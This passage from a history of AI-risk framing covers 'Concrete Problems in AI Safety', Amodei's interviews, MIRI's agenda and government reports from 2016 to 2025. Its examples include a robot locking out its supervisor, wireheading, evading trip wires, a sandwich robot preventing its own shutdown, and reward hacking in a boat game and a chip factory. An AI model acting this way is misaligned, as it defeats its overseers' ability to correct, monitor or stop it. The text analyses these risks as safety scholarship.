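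If a supervisor were going to come in after ten minutes and uncover the robot's cameras, covering them would only postpone the loss of 55 points. But a robot that could lock the door could cover its cameras, keep the supervisor out and lose nothing. The scoring formula has no term for the supervisor, so this would score better than cleaning. A weaker robot with the same formula is safe only because it can't lock the door.

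Amodei and colleagues point out that any reward has to be computed somewhere, perhaps in a sensor or a set of transistors, so a system that can act widely enough could tamper with it. Researchers call this wireheading. If a human supplies the reward, the system has an "incentive to coerce or harm them". Amodei and colleagues think this kind of reward hacking is particularly difficult to prevent. They suggest planting fake weaknesses as trip wires to reveal a system that tries to cheat, but warn that a sufficiently capable system might recognise a trip wire, avoid it and do less obvious harm elsewhere.

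A month earlier, Karnofsky had described much the same failure as a possible global catastrophe. His readers would have recognised it in the paper, but others might mostly have remembered the example of the mop.

The paper never describes a system that is far more capable than humans and takes permanent control of them. Amodei discussed such systems two months later on the podcast *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum*, where Conn also described the White House symposia. Amodei said that the paper's problems, in a system more powerful than humans, were how you get to some of Bostrom's scenarios.

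Amodei soon also had a real case of reward hacking, which he described to Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours in the interview *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017). A program was learning to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. It found a small lagoon full of targets and circled there collecting points, without ever finishing the race.

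"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" doesn't forecast how quickly AI will progress from a robot that closes its eyes to avoid seeing a mess to one that locks the door to keep people from correcting it. The paper notes that developers can usually correct today's reward hacks by trying again. If that progress takes ten years, developers will probably see some robots try to lock the door and fail before one succeeds. If it takes a week, the first attempt may succeed, and nobody may be able to undo it. Studying weak systems to make strong ones safe is therefore a better plan in a slow takeoff than in a fast one.

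"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discusses accidents but not the speed of takeoff, so it doesn't claim that takeoff will be slow or that there will be time to prepare. Anna, the imaginary researcher who expects a week-long takeoff, could have endorsed almost all of the paper, though she might have objected to the statement that AI is "likely to be overwhelmingly beneficial for humanity".

### What Amodei gave as his reasons

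Amodei openly gave presentation as one of his reasons. He told Wiblin that machine-learning researchers mostly thought AI safety was about machines rising up malevolently against their creators. Even researchers who knew better worried that talking about safety would feed such fears. Amodei found this silly and wanted to show that people could do safety research that didn't prey on those fears and still pointed towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans at most intellectual work. He said advocates shouldn't go around with "every other word we say being AGI". This admission is close to the best kind of evidence for respectability pressure.

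He immediately gave a different reason, which was that nobody can study an AGI because nobody can build one yet. His answer was to find a "short term bridge", a similar problem that researchers can test now. He had also been unhappy that people already worried about AI talked abstractly about utility functions and incentives. He thought their arguments rested on hidden assumptions and gave researchers little to do, so he wanted to change how advocates worked as well as how they sounded.

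He had said much the same on Conn's podcast in August 2016, where he called his difference with the safety community "more tactical". He was glad that somebody was thinking about extreme scenarios, but he wanted an "empirical feedback loop", in which a researcher suspects a problem, tests for it, finds that the system has one part of the problem but not another, and tries again. A year later he spoke of a "magic of empiricism" that keeps long chains of reasoning tied to reality. He admitted that work on today's systems might not matter for later ones.

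Amodei also told Wiblin that the paper followed an "explicit strategy". He was describing how he and his co-authors chose problems, not admitting that they had disguised their real worry. People tended to treat short-term and long-term safety as competing subjects, and he wanted problems that appeared in both, so that researchers could update their methods as AI improved. For distributional shift, the short-term example was Google's photo software, which had labelled a black person as a gorilla after training mostly on pictures of white people. In the long-term example, an AGI trained in a simulation breaks things when its makers let it into the real world. He also mentioned a superintelligence building its first Dyson sphere, a structure that surrounds a star to collect its energy.

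Olah and his coauthors could have hidden their interest in the long term much better. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, the post that launched the paper on Google's research blog, Olah (2016) complained that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative". But he also described all five problems as long-term research questions, "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems". Conn had noticed at the White House that researchers objected mainly to the long time horizon, so a writer who cared only about pleasing them would have left it out.

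Paul Christiano, one of the paper's authors, and Greg Brockman announced the paper for OpenAI in *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016). They wrote that many machine-learning researchers had wondered "just how much safety research can be done today", which suggests that the authors saw this doubt as the obstacle. Andrew Ng had raised the same objection with a joke about Mars, and the paper's list of experiments is a direct reply to it.

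Jeff Kaufman, a programmer and effective altruist who was looking into AI risk, interviewed Amodei in the summer of 2017 and published his notes as *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017). According to Kaufman, Amodei thought that safety research should be worth doing as ordinary machine learning even if one ignored long-term safety. His main concern was that AI was getting good at predicting and acting faster than people were learning to specify complicated goals. If AGI arrived before people had much practice, they could easily get the goals wrong, so the danger was greater the sooner AGI came. This concern implied some urgency, though it was not a claim about takeoff.

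### Presentation, method and belief

Amodei wanted to correct the picture of malevolent machines and to say "AGI" less often, which were matters of presentation. He also wanted experiments and results that would be useful anyway, but this was about research method. His opinion of takeoff was separate from both, and it complicates the suspicion that he was holding something back.

He told Wiblin that he preferred the term "AGI" to "superintelligence" because nobody knows "whether a machine will rocket past human level or not". Asked how much difference a very intelligent machine would make, he guessed that it could make things happen "pretty fast". But he thought this was hugely uncertain, because slow experiments or a lack of data might limit even a very clever machine, and he didn't think anyone knew what they were talking about.

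He saw no reason in principle why an AGI couldn't destroy humanity, and he also worried that people might deliberately use a safe one for bad ends. But he disagreed with people at MIRI who thought an AGI would probably destroy humanity. He thought it quite possible, perhaps more likely than not, that the way to make AGI safe would become clear as it got closer. He still thought precautions were reasonable, just as it is reasonable to install a fire alarm even though the smoke sometimes comes from a barbecue.

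Wiblin's listeners mostly took AI risk seriously already, so any pressure to please them would have pushed Amodei towards the more dramatic view. This makes his doubts about a sudden takeoff more believable there than they would be on Google's blog. Such doubts are an honest reason to leave a fast takeoff out of a paper. Christiano, who later gave it about one chance in three, had a similar reason. Leaving out speed also had a practical advantage, since the six authors didn't have to agree on it.

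The work that followed the 2016 paper supports the view that its motive was research, since people who only wanted a respectable way to talk about extinction wouldn't have needed to do it. Amodei had said in 2016 that he and his co-authors would follow the paper with experiments. Within a year he, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind had published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which deals with reward hacking and scalable oversight. In its method, a program starts by acting at random and now and then shows a person two video clips of its behaviour. The person picks the better one, and from many such choices a second program learns to predict what the person wants. The first program is trained to score well on that prediction, then produces new clips, and the process repeats. According to Kaufman's notes, the person's judgement could be requested only where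 the program was most uncertain, which saves the person's time. Later versions of this method helped to train ChatGPT and its competitors.

The paper's handling of shutdown is less reassuring. Shutdown sounds like a strange problem but can be tested, and it could easily have been the sixth problem on the paper's list. Amodei and colleagues mention it only in passing while discussing side effects, and call it "an interesting problem in its own right".

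There is an innocent explanation, though, for how *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* treats shutdown. DeepMind and Bostrom's institute at Oxford had just published a paper on interrupting AI systems safely, as Krakovna (2016) pointed out in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, a post for the Future of Life Institute. *Concrete Problems* also still covers wireheading, which is at least as strange a topic as shutdown. Its treatment of shutdown is therefore weak evidence of an effort to avoid odd topics.

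### A second agenda, with stranger examples

MIRI is a useful comparison because it had little reputation for conventional opinions to protect. In its June newsletter, MIRI (2016) already mentioned its own "new machine-learning-oriented research program." Jessica Taylor, who led the work, explained it that year in the MIRI talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. She began by stating the goal of learning how to train a smarter-than-human system to do large, useful tasks in the world. She also assumed, though without much confidence, that AGI might arrive within a couple of decades.

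Several of Taylor's problems overlap with those in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, but her examples are often more unsettling:

| Problem | Leading example in Amodei and colleagues | Example from MIRI |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating on the reward | A robot closes its eyes to avoid seeing dirt | A capable system takes the reward button from a human and presses it itself |
| Side effects | A robot knocks over a vase | A sandwich-making robot stops people from switching it off |
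| Unfamiliar cases | A factory-trained robot uses harsh chemicals in an office | A program that has seen only house cats has to classify a wild cat |

The sandwich robot has a 99.9 per cent chance of success if it simply makes the sandwich. There is a small chance that somebody will switch it off first, so a plan that prevents this might raise its chance of success to 99.9999 per cent. If the robot's only goal is to maximise the probability of making the sandwich, it will choose that plan, even though it doesn't value survival for its own sake. This example is as concrete as one about a vase, and it brings the listener much closer to the problem of losing control of AI.

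People with no wish to hide superintelligence also turned to machine learning in 2016, which is good evidence that the choice of subject wasn't mainly a disguise. But Taylor's talk shows that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* could have described its research without playing down superintelligence. If the research didn't require the milder examples and the criticism of extreme scenarios, they must have come from its authors' beliefs or their concern for the audience, and Amodei expressed both in interviews.

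The two groups worked differently. Taylor's worked example was a mathematical description of a program that keeps several models of the data and asks a human for help whenever their answers differ by more than a fixed amount. One can prove that the program will rarely need to ask if there are only a few possible models or if the models are simple, but the proof assumes that one of them is correct, which is unlikely in the real world. Amodei wanted to train systems and see what they did, which may have made it easier for him to write in the language of ordinary machine learning.

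Amodei and his colleagues were also closer to the people worried about catastrophe than a casual reader would have guessed. When Karnofsky recommended their paper that same week, he wrote that four of them were friends and technical advisors of Open Philanthropy, and he suggested reading it to see how far research could reduce the risks from advanced AI. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" itself thanks Karnofsky and Taylor for helpful discussions and notes that a Future of Life Institute grant programme had supported Christiano. These connections make it hard to see the paper as the work of engineers who had come to the subject by chance. They weren't concealed, however, since both the acknowledgements and Karnofsky's post were public.

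Google had its own reasons to like a calm tone. A week after the paper came out, Crowe (2016) reported in The Robot Report that Eric Schmidt, the executive chairman of Google's parent company, had co-written an article telling people to stop "freaking out" about AI. There is no evidence that Google asked the authors to play down the danger, but three of them worked there, and its research blog announced the paper.

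The evidence supports a modest version of the claim that advocates chose accident language because it sounded respectable. Amodei said presentation was one of his motives, but his research motive was probably stronger. Nothing he said suggests that he expected a fast takeoff and kept quiet about it. However, he gave his interviews after the paper came out, and the other authors left less of a record of their reasons.

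### Praise, politeness and indifference

The paper got a better reception than Amodei had expected. He said on Conn's podcast that reactions had been "extremely positive" and that he was a little surprised that the press had understood it. He remembered headlines praising Google for being practical or responsible. People who worried about long-term risk also liked the paper. Krakovna called it a milestone, and MIRI called it "a very promising new AI safety research agenda" in its next newsletter, which also listed coverage by Bloomberg, The Verge and MIT Technology Review.

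MIT Technology Review described the paper as Google's attempt at a "middle way". The article still opened with the question of whether machines could become a threat to humanity as a whole. The paper's milder language may have improved its authors' image, but it didn't keep extinction out of the coverage.

Amodei was especially pleased with the response from Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI and was one of the best-known critics of worry about superintelligence. "It's the right people asking the right questions," Etzioni told the magazine. He had complained earlier that talk of AI danger was too vague for scientists to engage with, and the paper addressed that complaint. He was less sure the experiments would prove useful, and said time would tell whether the answers were right.

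Etzioni had not changed his mind about catastrophe. In an interview with GeekWire the same year, he called existential risk "way overblown" and less likely than a deadly asteroid. Later in 2016 he published an article claiming that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity. A reply in MIT Technology Review, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that he had only asked experts when superintelligence would arrive. Bostrom had asked leading AI researchers about the danger itself, and more than half of those who answered saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or catastrophically.

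Etzioni is therefore a clear example of someone who approved of research on AI accidents without accepting the larger worry behind it.

Amodei told Wiblin that most of his colleagues at OpenAI thought safety was worth considering, but many doubted that anyone could work on it yet. When he showed them concrete research, some said they now saw how to work on safety. Others said the research was just machine learning and they didn't see what it had to do with AGI. Safety projects that look more like ordinary research need more explanation before people will connect them with a catastrophe.

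By August 2016 several people had told him they wanted to work on these problems. But when he spoke to Wiblin a year later, OpenAI had about 55 staff, and its safety team was just him and Christiano, with a third person about to join.

David Krueger, then a young machine-learning researcher who had given detailed feedback on the paper, saw researchers' attitudes change. Ten years later, he remembers that most AI researchers around 2014 didn't want to hear about existential risk, and some openly mocked it. They dismissed even Stuart Russell, because he was associated with methods that had gone out of fashion.

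By 2016, other researchers had become polite about Krueger's concerns. When strangers at conferences asked what he worked on, he would tell them that he was trying to stop AI from taking over the world and killing everyone. They would say that was cool and start talking about computer vision. If he asked whether they worried about it themselves, they said they mostly thought about their own research. He felt they were treating him like a member of a cult and changing the subject to avoid hearing about his beliefs.

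Krueger gives *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* some of the credit for this new legitimacy, along with the first workshop on AI safety at a leading machine-learning conference. Judging by his memories, the field came to accept AI safety as something a serious person could work on, but few other researchers became worried as a result. He thinks it took large language models to show the field that the problems were real.

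Polite indifference was roughly the response to expect from the paper's approach. Researchers who think of AI safety as another speciality can respect it and leave it to the specialists, as they would with speech recognition. Amodei was content with that, and said on Conn's podcast that he wouldn't mind if even a large part of the field took no interest, as long as enough people did the work. Polite indifference was not much more useful to Krueger than mockery, because he wanted his colleagues to ask whether their own research might end in disaster.

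### What the accident frame leaves out

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, wrote that they knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk at length. The agendas they reviewed included *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and two from MIRI. MIRI had warned about extinction for years, so embarrassment can't fully explain the lack of discussion, and technical papers also tend to focus on techniques regardless of who writes them.

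Critch and Krueger offered four possible reasons, without estimating how much each mattered. First, human survival involves so many people that it is a hard objective for any one researcher to pursue. Second, computer scientists had no habit of writing about the harm their work might do. Third, most research that might prevent extinction also helps with smaller problems, so researchers use those problems to explain it. Critch and Krueger called this "a feature, not a bug", and it is close to Amodei's argument about method. Fourth, the public first met the idea of AI wiping out humanity in science fiction, which puts some academics off. This last reason is respectability pressure.

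They listed poor discussion of existential risk among the social conditions that make a catastrophe more likely, and wanted somebody to check whether AI researchers felt able to state their views honestly. They also warned that a safety technique might work on current systems, fail on more powerful ones and leave people with a false sense of security. This risk is the main weakness in Amodei's plan to apply methods developed on weak systems to strong ones, especially if takeoff is fast.

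Other critics thought the paper said too little about the harm AI was already doing and the companies responsible. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared three of its five problems with real cases. In May 2016, six weeks before the 2016 paper came out, a Tesla on Autopilot crashed into a lorry in Florida after failing to distinguish the lorry's white side from the sky. The driver could have taken over at any time. American investigators named his over-reliance on Autopilot as one of the causes, and found that Tesla's method of checking drivers' attention didn't work well.

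The Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had a human safety operator, who was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review operators' behavior but rarely did, and the investigators blamed an "inadequate safety culture". In both cases the engineers had provided a way for a person to step in, but the people and companies involved didn't make it work. Both crashes fit the definition of an accident in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, but someone who studied only the software would have missed an important part of what went wrong.

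Raji and Dobbe's medical example is IBM's Watson, on which a cancer centre in Texas spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law prevented the system from using patient records, so it learned from official guidelines and journal articles. Regulators then approved a remarkable new drug after tests on 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their guidelines for treating lung cancer, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. No doctor trusted the system enough to use it on real patients. This is a problem of scalable oversight, since the designers had to replace the objective they cared about with one that was easier to evaluate. Raji and Dobbe suggest that some tasks may be unsuitable for machine learning, a possibility that a list of machine-learning research problems is unlikely to include.

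They also objected to the assumption that designers mean well. Netflix released its subscribers' viewing records so that outsiders could compete to improve its recommendations, and subscribers sued over their privacy. A company may build a system knowing that it will hurt people, in which case the system is working as its designer intended.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), whose title refers to a common measure of a classifier's accuracy, extends this criticism to most technical work on AI safety, including alignment. It argues that safety depends on the whole system of people, organisations and incentives around a machine. That is a good reason to study companies as well as software, but reward hacking is still a real problem, because even a well-managed company could write an objective that rewards a robot for closing its eyes.

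Critch and Krueger describe a catastrophe that could happen without any accident in the paper's sense. Companies gradually replace their workers with AI, and some people set up companies that AI runs entirely. These companies learn to mine, manufacture and trade with one another without human help. People then have nothing to bargain with, and the machine economy uses up the resources they need or poisons their surroundings. Every system in it might do what its designer wanted, since the harm comes from the economy as a whole, which nobody designed. The process could be slow and visible to everyone and still end in human extinction.

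## How AI risk was described to governments

Four months after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came out, a White House report reproduced its summary of five safety problems. The summary illustrates them with a cleaning robot that might, for example, break a vase or put a wet mop in an electrical socket. Amodei, who co-wrote the paper, had spoken at one of the public workshops on AI that the White House held that summer.

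### The White House report of 2016

The report was the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The council coordinates science policy across the American government. Its staff could draw on the workshops and 161 written replies from the public.

These officials already knew the strange version of AI risk. They described how an AI might design a better AI, which would design a better one still, until machines overtook humans in an "intelligence explosion" and left them "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". They concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

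They reached this conclusion mainly because they thought the danger was far off. The council agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away, and its covering letter said human-level AI was very unlikely within 20 years. The council also discussed takeoff speed, which Amodei and his colleagues had left out. In a footnote, it called explosive growth in intelligence "far from certain" and described another plausible path, in which machine intelligence keeps growing gradually even after passing the human level.

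The council also argued that the government didn't need to decide whether the fears were justified, because its policies for now should be almost exactly the same either way. Those policies meant dealing with the security, privacy and safety problems that people could already see and paying for some research on longer-term ones.

Waiting for a clear sign of superintelligence before preparing is safe only if the time between that sign and the moment when it is too late is longer than a government needs to prepare. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) quoted a 2016 Wired interview in which President Obama assumed there would be a very long warning period. He thought it prudent to watch for benchmarks of general intelligence. If it took three or five decades to arrive, he said, our children or grandchildren would see it coming and figure it out.

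But *p* can also be large. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature 23 years after Hiroshima. If an agreement on AI took as long, Obama's 30 years of warning would be enough. If the first clear sign came only at the start of takeoff, even a slow takeoff of four or five years would be much too short.

The council also described the paper's problems mildly, summing up the whole list as the question of how to "give intelligent machines common sense". That is a fair description of the robot with the mop, but a robot that locks the door to keep its supervisor out doesn't lack common sense, because it has correctly predicted what the supervisor would do.

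Some of the people who wrote to the White House had been much blunter. Andrew Critch, then at MIRI, wrote that researchers should not approach superintelligent machines by building them and seeing what happens. He wanted a theory that could predict a machine's behaviour before anyone switched it on, even for a test. Bostrom was more restrained. In the passage that MIRI reprinted, he offered four "shovel ready" research topics, borrowing a phrase that officials use for building projects that can start at once. Two of these, reward hacking and scalable oversight, were also in Amodei's paper. The other two were learning what people value and making sure people can halt a capable system in an emergency.

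Others urged officials to ignore superintelligence. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society in America, wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical of the idea as Bostrom had presented it. The US Chamber of Commerce thought fears of rogue AI rested on a misunderstanding. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, asked officials not to discuss AI in alarming terms when the risk was entirely speculative.

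The AAAI wanted the government to fund a new discipline of AI safety engineering. X, Google's laboratory for ambitious projects, endorsed the list in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as a guide to making better products. Accidents were therefore the part of AI risk on which Bostrom, Google and the sceptics could agree.

Candour doesn't seem to have harmed MIRI much on this occasion, since the council cited one of its papers, about the poor record of past AI predictions. A respondent from Boeing, who had more reputation to lose, was also alarmed, and wrote that general AI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences". But candour didn't achieve much. MIRI still called the report "very promising", because it acknowledged the debate and recommended some long-term research. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who had published a book on superintelligent machines in 2002, was less pleased. He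 argued in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* that officials had made weak recommendations because they underestimated what was coming.

### The proposal to say "AI accidents"

In autumn 2017, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum proposed that people worried about AI deliberately use this common ground. *An intervention to shape policy dialogue, communication, and AI research norms* recommended talking less about "AI risk" and more about "AI accidents", and openly called this a "strategic choice of language". It compared this to politics, where the same policy can be called "gun control" or "gun violence prevention".

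The writer had traced the history of the phrase. In 1984 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, wrote an afterword to a science-fiction novel in which he compared intelligent machines to the servants in *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*. He warned that people who let their servants choose how to carry out a wish expose themselves to "accidents and incidents", and may find out too late that the servants have misunderstood. In 2012 the philosopher Huw Price quoted Jaan Tallinn as saying that in pessimistic moments he felt more likely to die from an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease. The first formal definition the writer could find was in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

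Minsky and Tallinn were using "accident" for about the worst outcome they could imagine, so the word did not begin as a euphemism.

One argument for the new term was that it was more accurate. People used "AI risk" to mean any danger from AI, including unemployment and autonomous weapons, but also to mean a catastrophic accident in particular. A researcher who worried about racist algorithms but doubted there would be a catastrophe could therefore seem to deny that AI was risky at all. The writer wanted to put both sides on a single scale of accidents. Accidents that have already happened, such as the stock-market Flash Crash of 2010, are near the bottom. A housekeeping robot that cooks the cat when told to "Cook something for dinner" is slightly higher, and the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligence that sacrifices everything else to make paperclips, is at the top. The sceptic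 and the advocate would then disagree only about how far up the scale to worry.

The writer also thought the term would help inside governments. Officials may avoid bringing up extinction in a meeting because they risk ridicule, especially in a hierarchy. If the meeting is about accidents of every size, the largest ones are already on the agenda, and someone has to argue for removing them. The writer called this making catastrophe an "opt-out discussion item, rather than opt in".

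This is some of the clearest evidence that respectability pressure shaped the vocabulary, because the writer named ridicule as the obstacle and chose the words to avoid it. The aim was still to get superintelligence discussed, and an advocate who wanted to hide the subject would be unlikely to have included the paperclip maximiser on the scale.

The post also expressed hope that researchers' habits would change. It noted that engineers talk about preventing bridge collapses rather than about "bridge risk". Stuart Russell had said he wanted AI researchers to treat safety the same way, as part of what it means to build an AI system.

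The White House report gives some reason to doubt the plan. It included both the paper's list of accidents and a discussion of extinction, and the council easily took up the accidents while setting extinction aside.

The writer doesn't discuss takeoff speed in the post, but the scale could easily mislead people about it. The writer wanted listeners to move from the cat to the superintelligence by "simple, believable steps of induction". These are steps in an argument, and the events they describe needn't happen one at a time. An official could accept every step and conclude that society will see many medium-sized accidents before any large one. Anna, the imaginary researcher who expects a week-long takeoff, thinks the world might skip most of the scale.

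One reader, a public policy student who was used to getting funny looks for mentioning AI risk, promised to try the new phrase. Another objected that AI researchers might approve of preventing accidents with self-driving cars in mind, and that advocates would then cite that approval as support for Bostrom's much bolder ideas. A third expected computer science departments to relabel ordinary work as accident prevention if money became available, as chemists had relabelled theirs as nanotechnology.

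Someone also worried that the word "accident" would eventually acquire the same negative associations as "risk". Someone else thought the word gave no idea of scale and suggested "permanent loss of control of a hostile AI system". Someone replied that this phrase sounded especially like science fiction. Six years later, the British government was using "loss of control" in its official guidance.

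### Accidents for policymakers

The fullest attempt to explain AI accidents to American officials came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University that began in 2019 with money from Open Philanthropy. Arnold and Toner (2021) wrote in *AI Accidents* that they chose the subject because many people were already worried about the deliberate misuse of AI, but unintended disasters were urgent too. They may not have known of the forum post. They cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and took their classification of failures from DeepMind's safety team.

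Under that classification, a system can fail because it meets something unfamiliar, because its designers gave it the wrong objective, or because people can't monitor and control it properly. Arnold and Toner illustrated each kind of failure with invented disasters, many based on real incidents. In one, driverless taxis learn to brake when they see a human face, and thousands crash when cities put Bruce Springsteen's picture on their buses. In another, an American missile-defence system mistakes a glare over the Bering Strait for a missile attack and fires interceptors, and China orders a retaliatory strike.

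The strangest example is about a computer-chip factory. Its managers tell a program to minimise unplanned stoppages on the packaging line, and the program destroys the machines that make the chips. With nothing to pack, the line never starts, so it can never stop unexpectedly. The company goes bankrupt. This is an example of reward hacking, and it lets readers understand the logic of the paperclip maximiser without having to believe in superintelligence.

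Arnold and Toner asked Congress and federal agencies for measures such as a shared database of AI accidents and near misses, more money for safety research, a national testbed where developers could try out their systems, and cooperation with other countries, perhaps including China.

Their main text never mentions superintelligence or takeoff. It does discuss speed, but it means systems that act within microseconds, before a person can step in. They compared the spread of AI through society to the gradual spread of electricity. Edison patented his light bulb in 1880, and it took until 1925 for half of American homes to have electricity. They also expected that organisations might still be using models from 2020 decades later. These claims are about how slowly people adopt and replace technology, and a fast takeoff is compatible with slow adoption in most of the economy. But a reader who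 had never heard of takeoff would probably picture a long transition.

Aviation became safer partly because investigators studied each crash and airlines changed their practices before the next one. A database of AI accidents could make AI safer in the same way if the worst accident comes after many smaller, similar ones, which is less likely in a fast takeoff. Safety research and testing would be useful either way.

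Arnold and Toner did keep some strange ideas, however. They wrote that an AI system might "actively resist being controlled", and that it could learn to do so in training. Their example is an autopilot that overrides its pilots and crashes the plane into a hotel, because its designers had built it to smooth out sudden movements of the controls. Resistance to human control is close to the shutdown problem, which *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* mentioned only in passing. The example presents resistance as the result of a faulty stabilisation feature, which is easier to believe and much less frightening.

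CNAS (2022), a defence think tank in Washington, used the word "accident" even for trivial failures. Writing about AI in weapons, it explained that an AI accident can be tolerable when the stakes are low, and gave the example of an uninteresting Netflix recommendation.

### "Frontier AI" and "loss of control" at Bletchley

In November 2023 the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Its officials spoke of "frontier AI" and divided its dangers into misuse and "loss of control". They seldom used the word "accident".

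The term "frontier" came partly from industry. That July, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had formed a body to promote the safety of what they called frontier models. They defined these as models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quoted Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, who complained that this was a moving target that left existing models out of regulation. Read literally, the companies' definition does exclude existing models, since none of them can exceed the most advanced existing one. British officials changed the wording in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the event, defining frontier models as ones that "match or exceed" the most advanced models of the day. The new definition included the companies'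 current products.

The UK government said it focused its AI summit on misuse and loss of control because other international bodies were already dealing with bias, misinformation and job losses, and because the summit would have only about 100 participants. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reported the same explanation from British officials.

The British government's definition of loss of control was incomplete. It referred to risks from advanced AI that the government would want to see "aligned with our values and intentions", but not to what might happen if the AI wasn't aligned. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was much clearer in a speech a week before the summit. He said that in the most extreme and unlikely cases humanity could lose control of a superintelligent AI completely, and added that nobody needed to lose sleep over it yet.

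The summit's main product was *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), agreed by the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China. They accepted that frontier AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but replaced "loss of control" with a milder phrase. The UK government returned to "loss of control" in the chair's statement, which didn't need the other countries' agreement.

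| Document | Term for the danger | Wording about speed |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction to the summit | "Loss of control risks" | AI is evolving "with unprecedented speed", and models many times more powerful may come soon |
| Bletchley Declaration | "Unintended issues of control" | A "rapid and uncertain rate of change" |
| Chair's statement | "Loss of control" | "Leaps in capability" are a pressing concern |

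All three documents describe rapid progress, which is compatible with a slow takeoff. The phrase "leaps in capability" comes closest to suggesting a sudden change, though it could mean that each new model is much better than the last. Still, officials who had heard in 2016 that general AI was decades away now heard that they had to act urgently.

"Loss of control" covers as wide a range of events as "accident". A society might lose control gradually, by handing machines one decision after another for 20 years, or in an afternoon, if a machine takes it. In 2016 the AAAI used the phrase for ordinary faults in autonomous machines. But to most people it sounds more serious than "accident", and it describes what would make a catastrophe permanent, because people who had lost control could no longer correct the mistake.

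A member of the Effective Altruism Forum, commenting on *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, graded the declaration's wording "maybe B+". The commenter found it slightly better than expected, though it did not mention an AI takeover or the death of everyone. The declaration described the outcome more mildly than the White House report had, but was far more urgent about the timing. Officials in 2016 had used the word "extinct" but recommended almost nothing in response, while those in 2023 set up institutions without using the word.

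### From safety to security

Britain renamed one of those institutions three times in less than two years. It started as the Foundation Model Taskforce in the spring of 2023, became the Frontier AI Taskforce that September, and became the AI Safety Institute around the time of the summit. In February 2025 it became the AI Security Institute.

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the last change at the Munich Security Conference. He said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks and commit crimes like fraud and child abuse. It would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. He did not cite takeoff speed as a reason for the change.

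The politics of the word "safety" probably mattered as well. A few days earlier JD Vance, the American vice-president, had told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. That June the American government removed "safety" from the name of its own institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Britain wanted good relations with Washington, though Kyle didn't give that as a reason.

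In 2017 a reader predicted that the word "accident" would acquire negative associations, but this happened to "safety" instead. Advocates had found "safety" respectable because it sounded like engineering. By 2025 some politicians associated it with censorship and red tape, and people who had chosen it to avoid seeming outlandish had to look for another word.

The word "security" also suggests a different kind of danger. It usually means protection from an enemy rather than from accidents, and nearly all of Kyle's examples involved people misusing AI. But the name does not reflect all of the institute's work. Kyle said that the work would not change, and in July 2025 the institute announced a £15 million fund for research on alignment.

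### What advocates in Washington left out

Official documents rarely show what advisers chose not to tell officials. Two advocates discussed such omissions publicly around the time of the Bletchley summit, in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* (2023). Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, and OliviaJ were responding to Conjecture, a company that had accused many people in AI alignment of lying about how worried they were. OliviaJ had worked at Conjecture for about half a year and held a similar view to the company's until she moved to Washington, where she became more sympathetic to people working with the government.

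Her account of her own meetings describes strategic framing well. She found it hard to talk about an AI takeover because the idea takes a long time to explain and is many steps removed from the policy she was recommending. So she was often tempted to mention extinction briefly and then move to the closest true claim, usually that terrorists or foreign adversaries might use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

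Her defence of this starts from the official's position. She was proposing particular policies to officials, and wondered whether to give the reasons most likely to win support for them. An official can add a reporting requirement to a bill, but can do very little about a warning that everyone may die. If there are several good reasons for the requirement, it seems fair to lead with the one the official already understands.

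She also gave a strong argument against it. People in her field typically told officials that AI has great potential and great risks, that China might misuse it or that it might get out of control, and that the country should balance innovation and safety. She wouldn't call this lying, but she thought it didn't sound like someone who believes everyone might die. An official who hears it may mention catastrophic risk in a press release without taking a 10 per cent chance of disaster seriously. The approach works for a reporting requirement, but it works badly for the "extraordinarily difficult and unprecedented action" that she thought might be necessary, because officials won't take such action unless they have clearly heard the reason for it.

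There was little evidence that candour would have backfired. OliviaJ had heard second-hand of at least one case in which a congressional office took someone less seriously after they raised existential risk. Other staff members told her that such talk would be poorly received, but they gave no examples. She said this hadn't changed her mind much, since she already expected most people to find the subject weird. She wanted to know whether speaking plainly would make good decisions more likely later, even if it meant losing some credibility now.

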